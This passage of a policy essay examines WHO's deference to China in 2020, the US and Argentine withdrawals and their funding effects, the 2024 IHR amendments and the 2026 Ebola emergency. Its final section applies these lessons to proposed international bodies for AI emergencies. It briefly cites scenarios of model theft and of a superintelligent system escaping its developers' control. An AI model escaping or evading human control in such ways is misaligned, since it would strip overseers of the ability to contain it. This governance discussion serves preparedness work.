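SARS alone shows that WHO could criticise China and go on working there. Tedros's appeals in 2021 are weaker evidence, because by then WHO no longer relied on China for urgent information about how to fight the disease. It is therefore hard to argue that WHO had to praise China's transparency in January 2020.

It would take much more evidence to show that criticism would have produced better data. China became more open in 2003 under several pressures at once, and it did not hand over the missing records after 2021. What WHO asked for may have mattered more than how politely it asked. Reporting SARS cases honestly could help China end an epidemic that was damaging its economy. An inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 offered the Chinese government little except possible blame. The details WHO wanted in January 2020 were a mixed case, since they would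 have helped doctors everywhere but also exposed how much officials had concealed.

The cases also can't isolate the effect of China's power, because the diseases, the rules, the Director-General and the number of countries already affected all differed. The comparison leaves out disputes that WHO kept entirely private, which may have been more successful than the public ones. WHO's records of its talks with China between the meeting in Beijing and the approval of the Joint Mission would be more useful than another historical parallel, because they could show what WHO asked for and what China refused.

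## The funding withdrawals and their effects

The United States acted on its charges against WHO by withholding money, partly and briefly in 2020 and then entirely from 2025. Supporters can argue that the withdrawals punish deference and force WHO to reform. Opponents can answer that the withdrawals make WHO more dependent on China, the state WHO allegedly favoured. Both arguments depend on who pays WHO and on what terms.

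### How WHO is paid

Every member state owes WHO dues, called assessed contributions. The United Nations calculates each state's share mainly from the size of its economy, and the World Health Assembly approves the shares every two years, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. WHO can spend most of this money flexibly. Governments, foundations and other donors also give voluntary contributions, which they often earmark for specific activities. Dues once supplied most of WHO's revenue, but in 2024–25 voluntary contributions came to $5.9 billion, or 83% of the total, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026).

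For many years the United States has owed 22% of all WHO dues, the highest share the scale allows. Its dues recently averaged about $111 million a year and its voluntary contributions about $570 million, according to HHS. The voluntary contributions ranged from $105 million in fiscal year 2020 to $694 million in 2022. The United States was WHO's largest contributor before 2020 and again in 2022–23, when its dues and voluntary contributions together made up 15.6% of WHO's revenue.

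China matters to WHO's finances mainly through its dues. It now pays $138 million a year, $50 million more than in 2024–25, according to 송, in *중, 美 탈퇴한 WHO 최대 공여국 됐지만 역할 대체 어려워*, a South Korean newspaper report that draws on the South China Morning Post. That puts its earlier dues at about $88 million a year, or some 15% of the total. The current sum is consistent with 20% of all dues, though the report gives it as a little over 20% of WHO's budget, for which it is far too small. The Assembly raised everyone's dues by 20% for 2026–27 and the formula assigned China a larger share, so the increase does not show that Beijing chose to be generous. China ranked only tenth in voluntary contributions, which governments choose to make.

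### The withdrawal that never took effect

Trump halted payments to WHO in April 2020. On 29 May, 11 days into the 30-day deadline he had given Tedros, he announced that the United States would end its relationship with the organization. His administration sent formal notice on 6 July to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of WHO's membership. The notice period was one year, so the withdrawal would have taken effect on 6 July 2021. President Biden cancelled it on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and restored the funding.

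WHO briefly lost some American funding. The United States paid less than its full dues in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, then paid off arrears in 2021. Over 2020–21 it fell from first to third among WHO's contributors, according to KFF. By 2022 US voluntary contributions were the highest in a decade, largely because the country was supporting WHO's emergency work.

The funding withdrawal was a weak punishment because a Director-General who thought Trump might lose the November election had good reason to wait for the result before making concessions. No published evidence shows that Tedros reasoned this way.

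### The second withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14155, which restarted the withdrawal and halted funding. His government gave notice two days later. The UN's formal notification to other governments, *United States of America* (2025), listed 22 January 2026 as the effective date, under the terms on which Congress had approved membership in 1948.

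HHS declared the exit complete on that date. It reported that the government had ended all funding, recalled its staff and contractors from WHO offices, and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. American officials had also stopped taking part in WHO's committees and technical groups. The administration had already rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR.

The break may be less complete than that list suggests. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control took part in WHO's 2025 meeting on the composition of the seasonal flu vaccine. A senior HHS official told reporters that such limited contact might continue in February 2026. The Infectious Diseases Society of America feared that American experts would lose their place in the network that collects the flu samples used to decide the vaccine's composition.

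The United States has meanwhile been making its own arrangements, and by January 2026 it had signed about 15 bilateral health agreements, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion. It is also exploring agreements that would give it direct access to other countries' information about outbreaks, and has considered building a separate global system for detecting them. Some American states disagree with the withdrawal and are seeking their own partnerships with WHO.

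### Whether the United States has left

WHO's constitution contains no procedure for leaving. Its drafters deliberately left one out because they thought the fight against disease required every country to take part. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, and WHO accepted this. Congress also required that, on withdrawal, American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the organization's current fiscal year". No other member has such a right to withdraw, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*.

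The United States has not met the condition. In a report to the Executive Board in January 2026, Tedros put its unpaid dues at $260.6 million. Half was for 2024, which the Biden administration had left unpaid, and half was for 2025. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gives a total of $278 million for the same two years, and Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* gives about $280 million. Neither article explains the difference.

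Lawyers could dispute which year Congress meant by "current", and therefore whether the 2024 dues count, but the argument is hard to win because Washington has not paid for 2025 either. When NPR asked about the debt, the State Department offered no legal defence. It said it would pay nothing before leaving because WHO's failures had already cost Americans too much. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, complained that WHO would not return the American flag from outside its headquarters because it had not approved the withdrawal.

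Member governments avoided the question of the American exit for as long as they could. In May 2025 Tedros proposed sending it to the Executive Board, which would report to the 2026 Assembly, according to WHO's *Colaboración dentro del sistema de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). The board met in February 2026 and took no position. Before the Assembly in May, diplomats broadly agreed that it would be best to leave the matter ambiguous. One European diplomat hoped it would "go past quietly", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises*.

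The Assembly dealt with the unpaid American dues through a routine resolution on debtors. On 21 May 2026, one of its two main committees agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 unless the United States pays its dues for 2024–25. The resolution also listed nine developing countries in arrears, including Nigeria and Panama. After the Assembly closed, Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* (2026) described the suspension for 2027 as formally adopted. This was the first Assembly the United States had not attended.

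An organisation can suspend voting rights only for its members, so the resolution implies that the United States still belongs to WHO. Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, drew that conclusion, pointing out that the United States had failed to meet terms it had set for itself. The United States maintains that it has left, and KFF now counts 193 member states instead of 194. If WHO is right, the United States also owes dues for 2026, and its debt will keep growing.

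The ambiguity means that a future American president could probably bring the United States back into WHO the way the Soviet Union and six allied countries returned. Those seven announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, and WHO refused to accept their departure and classed them as inactive members. By 1956 all had returned, after paying a fraction of what they owed, and none had to apply again. But an easy return also makes leaving less risky, and the governments' reluctance to discuss the matter openly suggests that they are wary of offending Washington too.

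### Argentina's exit

Argentina announced on 5 February 2025 that it would follow the United States in leaving WHO. President Javier Milei's government blamed WHO for the long pandemic lockdowns and accused it of giving in to political pressure from some states. WHO maintains that it never recommended lockdowns, although Tedros had praised China for sealing off Wuhan.

The UN received Argentina's withdrawal notice on 17 March 2025, with effect one year later, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). Argentina had reserved no right to leave, so it relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it argued allows a state to withdraw, with reasonable notice, from a treaty that has no exit clause. Tedros advised the Executive Board that, based on past practice, members should not treat the notice as effective.

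The members did not settle Argentina's status either. In February 2026 the board adopted a draft from Argentina and Israel, without objection, recommending that the Assembly endorse the exit (Ahram Online, *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*). At the Assembly, Paraguay proposed formal recognition, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave Argentina's status open. They compromised on 22 May with a text that notes Argentina's letter, welcomes its future cooperation and finds no further action "desirable" at this stage (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*). Burci expects the UN to go on listing both Argentina and the United States as members.

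Argentina still belongs to the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional affiliate, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Says It's Not Withdrawing from Pan American Health Organization*.

### What WHO cut

WHO cut its planned spending for 2026–27 and dismissed staff. The table combines figures from KFF with those in *一毛未付？美退出WHO 北京喊捐159億兌現多少竟成謎* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) that draws partly on an internal WHO document obtained by Reuters.

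| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base budget for 2026–27 | $5.3 billion planned | $4.2 billion | 自由時報 |
| Whole programme budget | $6.8 billion in 2024–25 | $6.2 billion in 2026–27 | KFF |
| Staff | 9,401 in January 2025 | About 7,030 by June 2026 | 自由時報 |
| Departments at headquarters | 76 | 34 | 自由時報 |
| Senior executives | 14 | 7 | 自由時報 |

The base budget pays for WHO's regular work at headquarters and in the regions. It excludes emergency operations, polio eradication and some special programmes. The 21% reduction in the base budget is the difference between two plans for the same two years, so it overstates how far spending fell from one period to the next. The whole budget shrank by 9%.

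The internal document shows WHO losing 2,371 of its 9,401 staff, or 25%, by June 2026. It dates from November 2025, so the June 2026 total was probably a projection. KFF reports that WHO eliminated almost 3,000 positions, or 22%, in the first half of 2025. That implies a starting total of more than 13,000 positions, so KFF evidently used a broader count than the document did.

It is harder to say what WHO stopped doing. KFF reports that WHO cut or curtailed a number of activities. American voluntary contributions had supported polio eradication, maternal and child health, work on infectious diseases, and mental health services for victims of torture and trauma. These programmes were therefore among the most exposed, but the budget totals do not show how much each lost.

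The worst of the financial crisis may be over. In January 2026 WHO still had to find about $1 billion for its reduced 2026–27 plans. In late April Tedros insisted that WHO was stable. By May it had raised most of the money it needed for the two years, according to Surie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, but she called the situation "still fragile".

### How much of this the American exit caused

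WHO cut its base budget by $1.1 billion. Health Policy Watch attributes the reduction to the American exit, while 自由時報 also mentions cuts by other donors but gives no amounts. The American money was large enough to explain most of the reduction. By HHS's averages, the United States gave about $1.36 billion every two years. 송 puts its 2024–25 contribution at $958 million, though that figure may include dues the United States never paid.

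But we cannot simply subtract one sum from the other, because part of the American money went to emergencies and polio, outside the base budget. WHO was also short of money before Trump returned to office. The Biden administration had not paid the 2024 dues and pledged nothing new in the fundraising round WHO launched that year. WHO sought $7 billion in voluntary contributions through 2028, and donors have so far pledged $3.8 billion, according to KFF. Even with full American funding, WHO would probably still have had to cut spending, though less suddenly.

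The other members have partly made up for the missing American dues, but not for the much larger voluntary contributions. If the United States' share stays at 22%, the 20% increase in dues for 2026–27 means the remaining members owe about 94% of what all members together owed before.

### What China has promised and paid

With the United States paying nothing, China pays the most in dues, about as much as Japan, Germany, Britain and France together. On 20 May 2025, four months after Trump's order, China's vice premier, Liu Guozhong, told the World Health Assembly that China would give WHO an additional $500 million over five years.

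China's $500 million pledge is smaller than it sounds because it includes dues that China has to pay anyway. China's mission in Geneva said the total included increased dues, voluntary contributions and support for projects through a Chinese development fund, but it did not say how much would come from each. If the $50 million annual increase in dues counts, it would supply $250 million over five years, or half the pledge.

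Nobody outside the Chinese government and WHO can tell how much of the pledge China has paid. In WHO's fundraising list of May 2025, Switzerland had promised $80 million, Sweden $13.5 million and Qatar $6 million, while China's amount was still "to be confirmed". Seventeen months later, 自由時報 found no Chinese account of total payments and no WHO record that matched the whole pledge. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, suggested that the pledge might prove an empty promise. That goes further than the evidence, because the absence of a public record does not show that China has paid nothing, and its higher dues may already count towards the total. Still, China could easily publish the figures if it wanted credit for its generosity.

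China is also seeking WHO's top post. Diplomats told Reuters (*China plans late entry into WHO leadership race*) that it planned to enter Song Li as a late candidate to succeed Tedros. Song is a senior health official with 20 years' experience in maternal and child health and international cooperation. One diplomatic source saw the plan as a clear sign that Beijing wanted to fill the space the United States had left. China had formally nominated her by 9 October 2026, according to 自由時報. The Assembly will appoint the next Director-General in May 2027.

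Some observers doubt that China wants to replace the United States. 송 cites an analyst at the Atlas Institute for International Affairs, who argued in April 2026 that China would have to become the largest voluntary donor to lead WHO, and might well choose not to. He thought Beijing preferred to keep a low profile and focus on domestic priorities, and could favour its own channels, such as the "Health Silk Road", through which it works with countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China's low voluntary contributions fit his argument better than its candidacy does.

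### Whether withdrawal punishes deference and forces reform

The withdrawal has hurt WHO, but few of the people it hurt had any part in the decisions of January 2020. WHO expected to have about 2,400 fewer staff by June 2026, through layoffs, voluntary departures and other causes, and patients who relied on American-funded programmes may have lost services. Tedros, who chose to praise China's transparency, is still in office. China, which withheld the data, lost nothing and moved up the list of contributors. Even so, a future Director-General may remember that angering Washington costs WHO money. That could make WHO firmer with China, or just make it defer to the United States as well.

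A threat is also more likely to produce reform if the agency knows what it must do to avoid the penalty. Trump's 2020 letter specified no improvements, and he announced the break before his own deadline. In 2026 HHS complained that WHO had persistently refused to make "necessary reforms". But once Washington considered the exit complete, WHO could no longer prevent it by reforming.

The timing of WHO's main reforms gives little support to the idea that withdrawal forced them. In 2022, members agreed in principle to rely more on dues and less on earmarked money, aiming to fund half the programme budget from dues by 2030. They negotiated amendments to the IHR from 2021 and approved them in May 2024. The United States took part in both reforms. The shock of withdrawal in 2020 may have helped start them, but so did the pandemic, and no evidence separates the two effects.

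American pressure came closest to succeeding when Tedros changed his tone towards China. He criticised Beijing openly in 2021, and Gostin thought Western governments had influenced him. By then, however, the United States had cancelled its withdrawal and resumed its payments. It was pressing him from inside the organisation, although Trump's earlier threat may have given it more influence.

Some governments have used the second American exit to argue for change. Israel told the Executive Board in February 2026 that it should lead to a "brave conceptual overhaul" of WHO, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. In May the Assembly set up a process to propose reforms of the whole system of global health bodies, with a final report due in 2027. Shrinking health budgets were one reason for the process, so the loss of American money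 probably contributed. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* lists other reasons, such as duplication between agencies and the growth of national and regional capacities, but does not discuss how WHO should treat an implicated state.

Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control, rejects the whole strategy, arguing that leaving does not produce accountability or reform and "gives the U.S. less say and less warning". The loss of influence is already visible in the suspension of the American vote, which begins in May 2027, when the Assembly will appoint Tedros's successor. Unless the United States pays its debt, it could not vote against China's candidate even if it attended.

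### Whether WHO now depends more on China

WHO depends on Chinese money more than it did before, but not heavily. Two years of Chinese dues come to about $276 million, or less than 7% of the reduced base budget. By comparison, the United States supplied 15.6% of all WHO revenue in 2022–23. China's share would grow if WHO met its 2030 target of financing half the programme budget from dues. If the United States still paid nothing, China would supply about a quarter of the dues WHO receives, or roughly an eighth of the programme budget.

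Dues also give a state little leverage over WHO. A formula sets them, and a state that stops paying builds up arrears and can lose its vote. Earmarked voluntary contributions give a donor more control, because it can decide each time what to support and whether to continue. So far China has not replaced a large part of the American voluntary money, but if it did, WHO would have more reason to worry about displeasing it.

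In January 2020 WHO depended on China mainly for access and data, not money, and China still controls that access and data after the American exit. The exit also deprives WHO of some experts who could help it check what an implicated state tells it, such as the American scientists who took part in the Joint Mission.

Song Li's candidacy could matter more than the dues, because the dispute over 2020 was largely about how a Director-General used the powers of the post. To win, she would need the votes of many governments besides China's, and WHO's constitution would forbid her to take instructions from Beijing. Margaret Chan, whom China had helped to elect in 2006, declared an emergency quickly in 2009. But that outbreak had begun in Mexico and the United States, so it did not test her independence from China.

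## Whether new rules have made WHO less deferential

If weak rules caused WHO's deference in 2020, stronger rules should reduce it. Member states amended the IHR in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but they barely changed the rules that made WHO depend on China's cooperation. The reforms are therefore a poor test of that explanation.

### What the Independent Panel asked for

The Independent Panel concluded in 2021 that the IHR "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak immediately, without the affected country's approval, and to send experts to outbreak sites in any country at short notice. It also wanted the Director-General to serve a single seven-year term instead of a five-year term that can be renewed once.

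These changes would have given WHO less reason to court Chinese officials in January 2020. China could still have obstructed a visit or withheld data, but refusing entry would have broken a clear rule, and WHO could have published without China's permission. A Director-General limited to a single term would not have to seek re-election, though he would still need governments' money.

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, co-chaired the Panel. Their *No Time to Gamble* (2024) reviewed what had become of the Panel's proposals. The table combines its findings with those of Phelan and Gostin's legal analysis of the amendments, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (2025). Like Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, Phelan and Gostin had a stake in the reforms. Gostin sat on the committee that advised states on the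 proposed amendments, and Phelan advised some of the negotiators.

| The Panel's request | What states did |
|---|---|
| Power to publish outbreak information without the state's consent | Granted in small part: WHO "should" now inform other states if the implicated state refuses to collaborate, but limits on wider release remain |
| Access to outbreak sites at short notice | Not granted |
| A single seven-year term for the Director-General | No response by June 2024 |
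| Open, non-political recruitment of senior staff | Not achieved by June 2024: WHO was still filling top posts without open competition |
| Emergency declarations based on precaution and clear criteria, with more openness about the experts' advice | Granted in part: states must assess unexplained clusters of severe respiratory disease, and WHO must send them the evidence behind its temporary recommendations |
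| Dues that cover two thirds of WHO's base budget | Granted in part: states set a target of half |

WHO's power to publish information is the most disputed part of the amendments. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf think the amendments effectively allow WHO to publish faster, even when the state involved isn't cooperating. Phelan and Gostin describe a smaller change. Article 10 used to say that WHO "may" inform other states when a state refuses to cooperate, and it now says "should". This encourages WHO to use a power it already had in 2020 but does not extend that power.

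Article 11 also still limits the release of what a state has reported, so the narrower reading fits the text better. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf concede that the new wording is less clear than they wanted, and urge WHO and governments not to use it as an excuse.

States also chose "should" over the stronger "shall" in Article 8, which covers events that a government does not yet have enough information to notify. A government in that position should now keep WHO informed "in a timely manner", but the article sets no deadline. Phelan and Gostin think the choice of word was deliberate. They say governments understood the value of early reporting but wanted to protect their sovereignty and avoid new binding duties.

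Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, likewise found the new mechanisms mostly "soft, consultative, or voluntary", and weaker than an earlier draft. They conclude that states can agree on such rules if the subject is not too contentious and enforcement is not strict. The amendments create a committee of states to oversee how governments carry out the IHR, but it can only advise and assist them, and a state that hides an outbreak still faces no penalty.

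### January 2020 under the amended rules

The amended rules would have changed little in Wuhan. They would have required Chinese officials to use the IHR's flow chart to assess an unexplained cluster of severe respiratory disease, but Phelan and Gostin point out that the old rules probably required this too. The new wording mainly makes it harder for a government to claim that it misunderstood its duty.

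The stronger wording in Article 10 would not have helped either, because it applies only when a state rejects WHO's offer of collaboration, and China stalled without refusing. The amendments also do not cover the sharing of virus samples and genetic sequences, although the delay in sharing the genome is one of the best-documented failures of that month.

States rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below a PHEIC, although the Emergency Committee had asked for an intermediate level in January 2020. They added a level above a PHEIC instead, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC over an infectious disease that meets four further conditions, or is at risk of meeting them:

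- it spreads widely to and within several states;
- it exceeds the capacity of health systems to respond;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The new level might have helped in February 2020, when many governments did not understand that a PHEIC was WHO's highest alert. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf cite a study of 48 countries' laws, in which only eight mentioned a PHEIC while 18 mentioned a pandemic. Because the new level's definition covers a risk of wide spread, Tedros could have used the word "pandemic" officially before the virus had spread widely. However, the divided committee of 23 January would probably have been no more willing to recommend the higher alert than the lower one.

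No amendment covers how WHO speaks about governments, which Tedros was already free to decide in 2020. Rules that give WHO more power can reduce its need to flatter a government, but they do not make a Director-General speak candidly about one.

### Who rejected the amendments

South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, explains that amendments to the IHR bind every state that does not reject them in time. The 2024 amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

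Seven of the eleven countries that rejected the amendments said they would withdraw their rejections once their parliaments approved the amendments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected on political grounds, mainly because they saw the International Health Regulations as interfering with their sovereignty. China did not reject the amendments, so they bind it.

The American rejection is odd because the United States had started the process. In January 2022, under President Biden, it proposed a broad package of amendments, and it later sought a firmer way to make states comply. The Trump administration rejected the result on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. HHS claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that WHO would be able to "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions" and other measures. This claim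 is wrong because WHO's temporary recommendations remain non-binding. Tedros replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and that the United States had helped to negotiate the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*.

The United States, which complained most about WHO's deference to China, therefore rejected rules that put slightly more pressure on China to report outbreaks. The amended rules still apply to China, but WHO could not invoke them against the United States if an outbreak began there.

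### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, with 124 votes in favour and 11 abstentions. The United States did not vote for it. Unlike the IHR amendments, the agreement binds only states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had expected ratification to take three years or more.

States cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until they complete an annex, which they were still negotiating in late 2025. The annex would govern how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return, such as vaccines. It is the part of the reforms most relevant to the delay in sharing the genome. A government that expects vaccines or treatments in exchange for a sequence has a reason to share it that does not depend on WHO's praise. But those benefits would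 have to outweigh the lost trade and embarrassment that made secrecy attractive, which is doubtful for a rich country with its own vaccine industry.

The rest of the Agreement does not make WHO more independent of an implicated state. It denies WHO any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national policies, and it relies on the IHR's existing procedure for declaring emergencies.

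### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

The first emergency under the amended rules began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 16 May 2026, Ituri province had reported eight confirmed cases of Ebola, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 15 and 16 May, doctors in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, confirmed the disease in two travellers from Congo who had no apparent link to each other.

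Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May, without waiting for the Emergency Committee to meet. He told reporters that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. WHO had issued interim advice with the declaration, and it published the committee's recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

Skipping the committee saved about two days at most. The greater benefit was that a divided committee could not delay the declaration, as it had in January 2020. In 2026, spread to Uganda led to a declaration within two days, though it had not been enough to persuade the committee in the Congolese outbreak that began in 2018.

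Tedros was also willing to act on incomplete evidence. In the text of the declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO acknowledged that it did not know how many people were infected or how far the virus had spread, and treated this uncertainty as a reason for alarm. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed cases showed. In January 2020 the committee had treated a similar lack of data as a reason to wait. The new approach is close to the precaution the Panel recommended.

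In 2026, Tedros declared an emergency before consulting the committee, which no Director-General had done before. He may have changed WHO's practice because of what happened in 2020, but the amendments did not make the change possible. The old Article 12 already gave him that power in 2020.

The Director-General can declare an emergency before hearing the Emergency Committee only if the affected state consents, as Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains. Congo and Uganda agreed, and Tedros thanked them for their "frankness". He could have declared an emergency this way in January 2020 only if China had agreed.

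The declaration therefore shows that WHO can move quickly when the two governments involved cooperate and neither is a great power. Congo was fighting the outbreak in a war zone and had good reason to want the money, staff and supplies that a declaration can attract. A great power would need that help less and might be harmed more by the alarm. Tedros could still declare an emergency over its objections, but only after consulting the committee, and he would risk losing access or funding.

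The timing of the declaration also does not show whether the Panel's proposed single term would make a Director-General bolder. Tedros was in his second and last term, so he had no re-election to consider, like any Director-General under the proposal. But he did not have to defy anyone to make the declaration.

### Praise and travel advice in 2026

Tedros's thanks to Congo and Uganda resemble his praise for China in 2020. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf favour such thanks, arguing that governments "must be praised and never punished for their transparency". The advice is sound when a government has been open. WHO's statements give no sign that Congo or Uganda withheld data, but its statements in January 2020 gave no sign that China was doing so either, and the public learned only from leaked recordings that WHO's staff knew it was.

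WHO's travel advice in 2026 supports one of its defences from 2020. WHO told countries outside the region not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, saying that such measures "have no basis in science". It gave similar advice in 2020, when China was the affected country. Since the 2026 advice gave two much weaker states the same protection, the 2020 advice looks more like standing policy than a favour to Beijing.

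Some governments ignored the advice again. Within days, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. WHO still cannot stop such restrictions, which punish countries for reporting an outbreak. The next government to find an unexplained disease will have seen that Congo and Uganda faced restrictions even though they cooperated with WHO.

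A fast declaration also could not make up for slow detection. On 20 May, Tedros said he expected the numbers to rise because the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone noticed. By then Congo had 51 confirmed cases and WHO knew of almost 600 suspected ones. Völkerrechtsblog attributes part of the delay to American aid cuts, which had ended outbreak monitoring by thousands of community health workers. That may well be right, though fighting in Ituri would have made detection difficult anyway.

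### A second body that can raise the alarm

WHO is no longer the only body that can declare a health emergency across many countries. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency. Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox, and a more dangerous form was spreading from Congo to its neighbours. WHO declared a PHEIC the next day.

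The one-day gap is too short to show that Africa CDC pushed WHO into acting. But if Africa CDC declares an emergency and WHO doesn't, governments and reporters will ask why. In January 2020 no regional health agency was in a position to put similar pressure on WHO over China, and Taiwan, which was suspicious early, had no seat at WHO.

The order was reversed in May 2026. WHO declared the Ebola emergency while Africa CDC was still consulting its experts on whether to declare a continental one, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Because the two agencies have separate advisers, they are less likely to both miss an outbreak or to hesitate over it for the same reasons. But Africa CDC has its own member governments to consider, and may be as reluctant to offend a powerful African state as WHO is to offend China.

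### The proposal to declare American policy an emergency

In March 2026, Matthew Herder and colleagues argued in The BMJ that the United States government was causing a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). According to the University of Ottawa's *Experts call for global collaboration to mitigate the harms of US policy*, they cited the end of most American foreign aid, the withdrawal from WHO, cuts to programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and changes to the childhood vaccination schedule. They said these policies had already led to hundreds of thousands of deaths and made international outbreaks more likely.

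The legal argument has some basis in the IHR, which define an "event" as a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Roojin Habibi, a co-author and law professor at the University of Ottawa, stressed that the test for a PHEIC is risk and that WHO need not wait for outbreaks to get out of control. Habibi and colleagues thought a declaration could raise money and encourage governments to let manufacturers make patented medicines without the patent holder's permission.

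But no Director-General has ever declared an emergency over one country's political decisions, and there are good reasons not to. The IHR's procedures suit an outbreak that doctors can locate, measure and eventually declare over. A government's budget affects many countries, and experts would have to estimate how much disease it caused and how much would have occurred anyway. WHO had also lost a great deal of American funding, so a declaration would have looked like retaliation. Even the paper acknowledged that it could provoke Washington further.

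WHO did not adopt the proposal in the following months, since the Ebola declaration in May was the first PHEIC under the amended rules. It is unclear whether WHO answered the article. Even a refusal to answer would be weak evidence of deference to the United States, because WHO could reasonably have rejected the argument on its merits. Tedros also could not have used the quick route he took for Congo and Uganda, because the American government would certainly have objected.

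## How far the WHO case applies to a global AI emergency body

No international organisation does for artificial intelligence (AI) what WHO does for disease. Researchers and campaigners have proposed bodies that would receive reports of dangerous AI incidents and issue warnings, while the United States and China have agreed to warn each other directly. WHO's experience with China is relevant to both arrangements, although AI incidents differ from outbreaks in where they are likely to start, who holds the evidence and how outsiders find out.

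### Proposals for an emergency body

The most modest proposals copy the rules on what states must report. The IHR's four-question flow chart has an exception for a few diseases. A state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a comparable rule. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites both as precedents for raising an international alarm over some AI incidents before anyone is harmed. Its examples include the theft of a powerful model and a developer's loss of control over one.

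A list like this works only for dangers its drafters foresaw. The virus in Wuhan was new, so it wasn't on the IHR's list, and Chinese officials had to judge for themselves how serious it was. The first grave AI emergency may well be of a kind that nobody has listed either.

Jon Truby, a legal scholar in Singapore, calls for a fuller plan, according to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law at NUS. He wants a framework backed by the United Nations, with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. He worries that an AI system more capable than any human team could escape its makers' control, and he thinks separate reactions by governments and companies would be dangerous.

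*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper written for the British AI summit of 2023, proposes the most powerful of these bodies, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.) Only the consortium could develop AI using more than a set amount of computing power. Regulators would monitor advanced AI development for catastrophic risks, raise an alarm if the risk passed an agreed threshold, and then halt the development or withdraw access to the model. They would also hold drills to measure how long it takes to stop a company from training a model. WHO has no comparable power and can't send a doctor into a country without an invitation.

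### Which incidents would count

An AI body would have to sort through many reports. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) counts about 400 documented AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, using data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Few of these incidents would concern governments outside the country where they occurred.

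Gomez and colleagues have tried to work out which ones would. Starting from 27 possible considerations, they settled on eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor of that?
2. Does the incident fall within the body's remit?
3. Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it?
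4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that the assessor should treat them together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor "escalates" an incident, meaning that it needs an international response, if the answer to the third question is yes or if harm at level 4 or 5 spreads across borders. The assessor issues an "alert" for lesser incidents that other countries should know about, and discards the rest.

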